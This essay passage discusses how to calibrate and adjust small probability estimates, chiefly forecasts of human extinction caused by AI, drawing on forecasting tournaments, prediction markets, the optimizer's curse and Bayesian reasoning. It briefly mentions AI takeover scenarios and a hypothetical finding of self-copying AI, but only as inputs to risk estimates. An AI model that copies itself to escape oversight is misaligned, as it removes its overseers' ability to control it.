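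The last two rows of the table are nearly the same, so the test cannot distinguish a true chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000,000. In both cases, the researcher should expect to see no events. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 independent questions. If she asked about one event in each of 200 countries every year, collecting them would take 150 years. For a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, she would need about three million questions.

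Real events also tend to share causes, which weakens the test. Suppose the 300 questions are about whether particular banks will fail, and all the banks will fail if there is a financial crisis but none will otherwise. The researcher has then effectively asked one question, whether there will be a crisis. If a crisis has a 1% chance, 1% is the correct forecast for every bank, yet she will see no failures 99% of the time.

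Even a good test's results might not apply to forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record would convince nobody, because elections have nothing to do with aliens. This is a strong objection to treating a good record as proof of insight into AI, but a weaker one to treating a bad record as a warning. Never going below 1% is a habit in using numbers, and a forecaster could easily carry it from one subject to another.

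### Calibration at the low end

The largest relevant body of forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that they stayed accurate year after year, whereas scores that were due to luck would be expected to fall.

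Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 of the project's forecasts to test whether fine distinctions between probabilities made forecasts more accurate. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider range and measured how much the Brier score got worse. If forecasters were choosing between 1%, 2% and 4% more or less at random, rounding would not worsen the score.

They tried two scales with seven categories each. The first had equal categories, so every forecast below about 14% became 7%, and the superforecasters' scores were 40% worse on average. The second was the American intelligence community's official scale, whose lowest category, "remote", ends at 5%. Their scores were only 6% worse on that scale, seemingly because its narrower categories at the two ends preserved much of the information in the superforecasters' forecasts.

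The percentages look large partly because the superforecasters' original scores were so low, with a median of 0.032. If someone gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding her forecast to 7% adds only 0.005 to her score. The average percentage was also much larger than the median percentage, which was 10% for the equal categories and 1.7% for the official ones.

Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped across the whole percentage scale, which is good evidence that superforecasters use the bottom of it sensibly. Raising a forecast from 1% to 3% makes the expected score worse only if the event's true chance is below 2%, so events that these forecasters put close to zero were probably very unlikely.

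The data provide much less evidence about probabilities below 1%. Mellers and colleagues describe the finest scale in the rounding analysis as having 101 categories, one for each whole percentage from 0% to 100%. If an event's true chance is 1 in 1,000, reporting 1% instead worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001 per question, a difference that no study of 380 questions could detect.

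Many of the project's low forecasts may also have been low because little time remained, rather than because the event was inherently rare. On average, people made a forecast 76 days before the question closed. A leader who looks vulnerable in January may be almost certain by the last week of February to stay in office until a March deadline, and it takes little skill by then to put the chance of losing office at 1%. A forecast of extinction by 2100 isn't made easier by a deadline that close.

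Evidence from other platforms is mixed. Metaculus is a website where people forecast for points. Its *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) found that users were well calibrated, "especially for low probabilities". The plot behind this claim covers the better predictors on only 48 questions, and its lowest category runs from 1% to 5%. Even if all 48 events had a 3% chance of happening, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of them happened, so the plot can't distinguish a 3% chance from a 1% chance.

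On Kalshi, by contrast, Bürgi and colleagues found that cheap contracts won too rarely to justify their prices, though a price need not match what traders believe. Metaculus users have no money at stake and can enter a low probability without finding anyone to bet against them. The platforms' results may therefore differ because they turn opinions into numbers in different ways, so a finding from one can't be used directly to correct forecasts from the other.

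A good overall score does not show whether a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, which analyzes data from another prediction market, reports a Brier score of 0.025 for prices at a 24-hour horizon, but warns against comparing this with superforecasters' scores because the questions differ so much in difficulty. Someone who correctly gives a 1% chance to each event on a long list will average 0.0099 without knowing anything else about the events.

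Questions about AI have been much harder to forecast. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reports a Brier score of 0.207 for the website's community forecast on yes-or-no questions about AI. That is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but no better than the average score from correctly giving every event a 29% chance.

### The tournament's resolved questions

The 2022 tournament is the only large study in which the same people forecast both extinction and a long list of nearer events. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of its 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared those outcomes with the forecasts.

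Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. The difference between the best and worst groups of participants, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change, and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that leaves out surprises is hard to beat on such questions, and it would also give the right answer about extinction every year until the year extinction happened.

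Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests. In each case, both groups had thought the eventual result unlikely:

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
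| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One of these results alone would prove little, since things with a 9% chance happen regularly. If the four were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But they are not independent, because a person who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will be wrong about all four. It is safer to treat them as one or two surprises. They favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', but by much less than four independent results would.

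Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technical progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

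In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts. This made them more accurate on the resolved questions about hydrogen and carbon capture, and less accurate on those about AI. Their low estimate of extinction may come from the same expectation.

More recent forecasts of AI progress look too low as well. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts and superforecasters how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The institute concludes that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

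A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the improvement was smaller than it looks from individual models' scores. The institute's conclusion still seems right because it fits earlier results on four other tests, but one score on 15 problems adds only a little to that evidence.

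### From AI progress to extinction

If forecasters were too sceptical about AI's abilities, that is some reason to think they are also too sceptical about its dangers. Extinction caused by AI presumably requires very capable systems, so forecasters who learn that such systems are coming sooner than they expected have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk by 2100.

How much she should raise her estimate depends on what she expects capable AI systems to do. In the tournament's follow-up questions, superforecasters who assumed that AI would transform the world gave a median estimate only about four times their original, still a sixth of the experts'. The remaining gap reflects disagreement about whether powerful AI would kill everyone, which none of the resolved questions tested.

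The results on AI tests count against a general rule that forecasters' small probabilities are too high. The people who gave the Olympiad forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% could have given higher numbers. But these results also do not show a bias in how people handle small numbers, because someone can use probabilities carefully and still put them too low after misjudging how fast a technology will advance.

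Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions has not shown whose extinction forecasts to trust either, though 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest correlation between their accuracy and their extinction forecasts. The institute hopes to learn more in 2030, when the next large group of questions resolves.

One question is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters' did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' forecast will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts' did (99% against 91%). An event with a low forecast is therefore very informative if it happens, but many such events must fail to happen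 to establish much about which group forecasts better.

### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme events

Some critics think the whole approach fails for extreme events. In a 2022 paper, Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his colleagues call the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that tries to estimate the probabilities of extreme outcomes through "sports-like" tournaments. They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest events on record to estimate how often even larger ones occur. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, quotes the paper and responds to it.

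Skeptics of forecasting are especially concerned with fat-tailed risks, such as pandemics and wars, where a single event can outweigh all earlier ones combined. If most of the harm comes from one event in ten thousand, a forecaster can be right about all the others and still fail to predict most of the harm. Tetlock and colleagues describe the objection with a climate example, in which a 10% improvement in forecasts of next year's global temperature is useless if the forecasters miss a 0.0001 chance of a sudden 3°C rise.

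Tetlock and colleagues reply that superforecasting was never meant for very rare events. The agency that sponsored the tournaments wanted questions that would resolve soon and were neither too easy nor too hard to forecast. Its question writers therefore chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and superforecasters proved their skill on those. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". They add that nobody had tested this, and that neither they nor their critics know how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

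This concession is important because Tetlock also helped to organise the 2022 tournament. Being a superforecaster is evidence of skill on questions about as uncertain as an election, and a 0.38% risk of extinction is well outside that range.

An example in the reply shows why rare events are harder to forecast even if a forecaster's skill stays the same. Tetlock and colleagues estimate roughly that superforecasters who set their alarm threshold to catch 50% of real threats would also raise an alarm in 16% of cases where there is no threat. For ordinary forecasters, that false alarm rate would be 31%. If half of all suspected threats are real, a superforecaster's alarm is right 76% of the time. If one in a thousand is real, an equally skilled superforecaster raises about 320 false alarms for every real threat caught, and an ordinary forecaster raises about 620. The superforecaster still raises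 about half as many false alarms, but a government that acted on every alarm would nearly always be acting on a false one.

Tetlock and colleagues' main argument against Taleb is that nobody can avoid judging the probability of rare events. Taleb and colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous and limit their call for precaution to systemic risks, which can spread through a whole system and ruin it. But people have told stories of global ruin about both genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A government that dismisses one such story and acts on another has judged the second more plausible, even if it writes down no number, and other people can at least check a number that is written down.

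That seems right, but it supports the practice of stating probabilities, not the accuracy of any particular estimate. Extreme value theory does not establish that accuracy for AI either, because it suits hazards with a long record of smaller events. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable record, and it is unclear which smaller accidents, if any, could be used to estimate the probability of extinction.

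## How far to adjust a reported risk of AI catastrophe

AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Nobody can use a record of resolved forecasts to tell whether that is too high, so anyone who adjusts it has to rely on general arguments about how people arrive at such numbers. Some of these arguments are reasons to lower the figure, while others are reasons to distrust very low estimates.

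### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and they give many reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. The first is selection bias. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks AI is that powerful can reasonably think it might do enormous harm. People who worry about existential risk may also be more likely to take up forecasting.

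Narayanan and Kapoor add that in AI safety circles, quoting a high "p(doom)" (slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster) seems to have become a way of showing commitment. If so, some people may report a higher probability than they believe.

Both effects are plausible, but there is no estimate of how large either one is. Selection also doesn't show that the selected people are wrong, because good arguments would attract believers too. Volcanologists probably worry about eruptions more than most people do, but people don't halve their estimates for that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly answer that events would soon correct a volcanologist who exaggerated, whereas little evidence could correct an AI researcher who did.

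Their argument about scoring is weaker. They think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report something near the top of that range, because the logarithmic rule heavily penalizes very low forecasts when the event happens. If a forecaster finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally plausible values for a risk, for example, the mean is 3.4% and the median is 0.1%.

| Report | Penalty she should expect under the logarithmic rule |
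|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.234 |
| 3.4% | 0.147 |
| 10% | 0.179 |

She does best by reporting the mean, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. They suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively call her true belief. But if she judged many separate dangers this way, and each of her three values was right a third of the time, about 3.4% of the dangers would happen, so the mean would not exaggerate the risk even though it is 34 times the median. Participants in the tournament also earned no direct reward for their own long-range forecasts, so a fear of infinite penalties is unlikely to explain the 3%.

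### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons for this less persuasive. They set those reasons aside because people cite high estimates to argue for restricting AI development, and those who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their numbers.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper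 limit on an acceptable risk from AI.

It is hard to see how anyone could show that a new technology meets that standard. Price accepts that his principle might seem to prohibit almost anything if the imagined disaster is big enough. He replies that this is not a problem for AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply relies on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor think are inflated.

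Both burdens of proof concern how to act on an uncertain estimate, and neither is a reason to change it. Karger and colleagues took this position in their 2022 proposal for forecasting tournaments. They wanted forecasters to aim for accuracy and policymakers to decide afterwards how much worse it would be to miss a real danger than to act on a false one. If politicians ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate them rather than raise the forecast. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks restrictions on AI would be very harmful should consider that harm when choosing a policy, without changing the probability.

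Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the Normal Tech essay raises two objections that seem right. The reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would increase the risk, but the reader doubts that people who consider the risk unknowable can be confident of this.

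### The optimizer's curse

When people rank many options by uncertain estimates, the top option tends to be there partly because someone overestimated it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If AI ranks first on a list of threats to humanity, the estimate of its risk may be too high for the same reason.

The effect can be very large. If an analyst estimates 100 threats that each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000,000, and her errors have a standard deviation of a factor of 10, her highest estimate will typically be about 300 times too high, or roughly 1 in 3,000. If the standard deviation is a factor of 100, her highest estimate will typically be about 100,000 times too high, or roughly 10%.

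This example assumes that all the threats are equally dangerous, so their estimates differ only because of errors. If some threats are much worse than others, the top of the list is more informative. The standard correction moves an estimate towards the average threat on a logarithmic scale, by an amount that depends on the spread of the true risks relative to the spread of the errors. The table applies this correction to an estimate of 5%, again with an average threat of 1 in 1,000,000. All the inputs are invented.

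| Standard deviation of true risks | Standard deviation of errors | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 100 | Factor of 10 | 0.57% |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 10 | 0.022% |
| Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 | 0.0009% |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 600, and they can't be checked because the true extinction risks are unknown. The average of 1 in 1,000,000 is also an assumption. Errors that raise every estimate equally don't affect the ranking, so the curse is weaker if forecasters who overrate AI also overrate other dangers. In the tournament, people with high estimates for AI tended to have high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats, though nobody knows whether those estimates were too high.

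The tournament's organisers asked about AI partly because earlier writers had ranked it highly, although participants did not pick it from a list of a hundred threats. The curse is therefore a good reason not to treat AI's high rank as further evidence that the estimate of its risk is right. But readers can't use the curse to correct that estimate unless they already have a view about how dangerous a typical threat is.

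### Flawed arguments and very low estimates

Doubt about a calculation can also raise a very low estimate, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million risk that came out eleven times higher. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where A means that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one, a reported risk of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million.

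The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

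This makes it hard to defend the public's second answer, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. Someone who reaches that figure by an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong must also believe that the risk is below 1 in 15,000 even if the argument is wrong. Otherwise the chance of error alone would push their total above 1 in 15 million.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk. They answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They add that the same doubt would lower an estimate close to 100% and barely change a moderate one, perhaps moving it from 10% to 10.001%. They also note that a second, independent argument for safety reduces the chance that every argument is flawed.

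The formula doesn't set the same minimum for every estimate, because catastrophe may be very unlikely even if the argument behind the estimate fails. Some very small probabilities are also reliable. A lottery, for example, would soon go bankrupt if it had badly miscalculated a 1 in 100 million chance of winning. So the case for distrusting tiny estimates is strongest for poorly understood dangers, which include AI but not asteroids.

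The same formula limits how far doubt can reduce a high estimate. A reader might think that an expert's argument for a 5% risk has only a 10% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 0.01% if it isn't. Her estimate is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or about 0.5%, which is about 50 times what it would be if she ignored the argument. To get down to 0.02%, she would have to be about 99.8% sure that the argument is unsound.

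### Biases that make extinction easy to dismiss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about AI, suggests in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because they have never experienced it. He cites research on people living on flood plains, who seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. When dams prevent small floods, people take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rises.

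He also writes that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%, which is higher than most people guess. Extinction could happen in many ways, so people might underestimate the total risk even if they judged the risk from each cause correctly.

Yudkowsky cites evidence of overconfidence in people who give very long odds. Researchers asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were. When people gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right, they were right only 90% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert says "a million to one" without data or a well-tested model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he says this is not an exact conversion.

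That rule can't apply to every remote danger. If it did, about five of every hundred disasters that experts had dismissed as million-to-one chances should have happened, since odds of 20 to 1 against are a probability of about 5%. A question with two possible answers, one of which must be right, is also very different from a question about a specific disaster.

Yudkowsky also lists errors that can lead people to overestimate a risk. In one study, a group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. A vivid story or film about an AI takeover could inflate an estimate in the same way. Yudkowsky complains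 that journalists cite *The Terminator* as if it were a precedent.

Detailed reassurance can also mislead people. Someone might argue that AI will be safe because companies will test it, governments will regulate it and engineers will be able to switch it off. The argument may sound more convincing with each step, but if safety requires all three, each step is another thing that could fail.

Nobody can add up these biases to find their net effect, because researchers measured them on different tasks and mostly not on extinction. Yudkowsky cautions against accusing opponents of bias before showing that they have their facts wrong. He quotes the writer Robert Pirsig's remark that the sun may be shining even if the world's biggest fool says so. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's own list of biases and to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that risk estimates are inflated.

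### Undoing compression with a formula

The log-odds model of frequency judgments can be used to quantify a suspected bias. If people's answers drift towards 50%, dividing the reported log-odds by k recovers the belief behind them. The values of k below are illustrative, because nobody has measured k for forecasts of extinction. The last column shows the result if answers drift towards 1% instead.

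| Reported risk | k = 0.7, drift towards 50% | k = 0.5, drift towards 50% | k = 0.5, drift towards 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 0.28% | 21.5% |
| 3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.38% | 0.035% | 0.0015% | 0.14% |

The AI experts' 3% falls to 0.7% or 0.1%, depending on k, if estimates drift towards 50%, but almost triples if they drift towards 1%. A reader who chooses the second column over the fourth has therefore already assumed that the experts exaggerated, and the formula only determines by how much.

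Even strong compression does not explain why the public's estimate of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds and showed examples. Compression could account for the whole drop only if k were about 0.18, and someone with that k who believed a risk was 1 in 1,000 would report about 23%. The YouGov answers on minority groups fit a k of 0.25, which is unusually strong compression, but correcting a reported 5% for it gives only about 1 in 130,000.

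The correction also gives a doubtful result for natural risks. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes other than disease at 0.0043%. With k = 0.5 and a drift towards 50%, this would mean they actually believed the chance was about 1 in 540 million. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or 1 in 13 million over the 78 years of the forecast. Such an impact might not kill everyone, but it would be odd if extinction from all these natural causes together were forty times less likely than a large asteroid impact alone. Either the superforecasters' answers about natural risks were much less compressed than this correction assumes, or they greatly underestimated the risk.

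Random error also prevents a reader from simply reversing the formula, as with the judge who confused 1% and 10% hazards.

### Treating the report as evidence

A reader can avoid these problems by asking how much a report should change what she already thinks. The following numbers are also illustrations. Before hearing from any expert, she gives a 20% chance to the claim that the risk from AI is substantial. She thinks that experts would report 3% or more with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. They report 3%. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

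(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

Now suppose she accepts what Narayanan and Kapoor write about selection and signalling, and concludes that experts would often give such a number even if the risk were not substantial. She raises the probability that they would do so from 0.2 to 0.6, and her new probability that the risk is substantial is 0.16 / 0.64, or 25%.

To turn these beliefs into a single risk, take "substantial" to mean a 5% chance of catastrophe, and assume a 0.01% chance otherwise:

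| Chance that experts report 3% or more if the risk is not substantial | Her belief that it is substantial | Her overall estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 20% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.0% |

In the last row, experts are equally likely to give the number whether or not the danger is real, so their report is not evidence either way and her estimate stays at 1%. Inverting the log-odds formula with k = 0.5 would have given her 0.1%, a tenth of her original estimate. Distrust of a report is a reason to give it less weight, but it can't justify going below the estimate she would have made without it.

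A reader should lower her estimate of the risk after hearing an expert estimate only if experts were more likely to give that estimate if the risk is low than if it is high. For example, she might have expected experts to say 30% if the danger were serious and 3% if it were not. Hearing 3% would then reassure her, even if that number sounds high to someone else.

The same reasoning applies to low reports. A forecaster who assumes that the world changes slowly might put the risk of extinction from AI below 0.5% whether or not the danger was real. Her low figure would then be as uninformative as an activist's high one.

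Agreement among many people is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. With the 0.8 and 0.6 above, ten independent reports would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 82%. If all ten experts had read the same book and trusted it, their reports would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single report.

Kauk (2026) reports an extreme case of agreement in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which asked 241 language models a question that AI researchers had answered in a survey. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Giving the models more room to reason hardly changed their estimates. The models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement probably reflects what people have already written more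 than 241 separate assessments.

### Figures from experts

An expert's estimate is most useful when it comes with reasons a reader can check. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 3%, but a quarter of them put it at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Reporting only the median leaves out this wide disagreement.

Self-selection among respondents is a good reason for caution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 specialists, warns that experts who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than others in their field, and that their probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters'. The remedy for self-selection is to find out what the missing experts think, or to give the group's median less weight, rather than to reduce each expert's estimate.

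Narayanan and Kapoor advise readers who use the estimates at all to prefer those of forecasters to those of AI experts, because earlier research found that specialists forecast less well. Karger and colleagues likewise expected specialists to predict too many events that fit their theories, though they thought specialists might be better at choosing early warning signs. But on the questions resolved so far, the tournament's experts were about as accurate as its superforecasters, and their forecasts of AI progress were closer to the outcomes. These results are too limited to justify preferring the experts' estimates of extinction risk, but they are reason enough not to ignore them.

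A reader should also ask what the expert assumed about safety work. A commenter on the Normal Tech essay illustrates the problem with the example of asteroids. If astronomers were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but that would be a terrible reason to stop watching for them. An expert's 3% may likewise be the risk that remains if companies and governments make a serious effort to control AI, and the risk without that effort could be much higher.

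### Figures from superforecasters

A superforecaster's record is a reason to trust how she handles evidence and probabilities, but not to trust any particular estimate below 1%. Such estimates may be biased, and we don't know in which direction. The superforecasters were surprised by AI progress, which is a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate somewhat. The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates, which is a weaker reason to reduce it.

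Conditional questions can test whether a very low figure is consistent with the forecaster's other beliefs. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of Metaculus, describes a forecaster who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack carried out with AI, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because the possibility of an attack already contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. She has to raise her total, or accept that the attack is less likely or would raise her estimate by less than she said.

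The sceptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration pass this test. They gave a 1% chance to the finding about self-copying AI that would raise their estimate to 1%, so it contributes only 0.01 percentage points to their total of 0.1%.

The same reply argues that changes in a forecast are informative. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. A forecaster whose numbers are too high or too low will probably err in the same direction each time, so a rise from 0.4% to 2% could show that something has changed even if both figures are wrong.

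Averaging the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% with equal weight gives 1.7%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%. Averaging the probabilities is right for someone who thinks one group is correct but can't tell which, while averaging the log-odds suits someone who thinks both groups have made errors of similar size on a logarithmic scale. The choice of method changes the answer by less than a factor of two, much less than the compression formula does.

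### Figures from the public

The public's estimates of 5% and 1 in 15 million are poor starting points for any correction. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 17,000, but that may not match what any respondent believed, and a different list of examples would have produced a different midpoint. General surveys are therefore not a suitable source for a probability of extinction.

Surveys are still useful for finding out which dangers worry people most, what they want governments to do, and whether their concern is growing. Researchers should use the same wording, the same answer scale and similar samples in each survey. The high answers that Kestin and Soares collected at Harvard don't show that concern has grown since the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because the two surveys sampled different groups.

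### Numbers inferred from choices

Overweighting matters most when someone infers a probability from what people buy or avoid, because people may pay a lot even when they estimate a low probability.

Some payments are inconsistent with any set of beliefs. Yudkowsky describes a study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they were willing to pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $7.44 for cover on the entire trip. An analyst who treated these payments as proportional to risk would conclude that the students thought the flight home was more than twice as dangerous as the entire trip, which included that flight.

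Large differences in risk can also lead to much smaller differences in what people will pay. In another study he cites, researchers raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water by a factor of about 600, and the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If governments and donors respond to extinction risk in the same way, an analyst can't tell from their budgets whether they think the risk is 0.01% or 5%. The analyst has to ask them for the probability directly, and ask separately how they decided what to spend.
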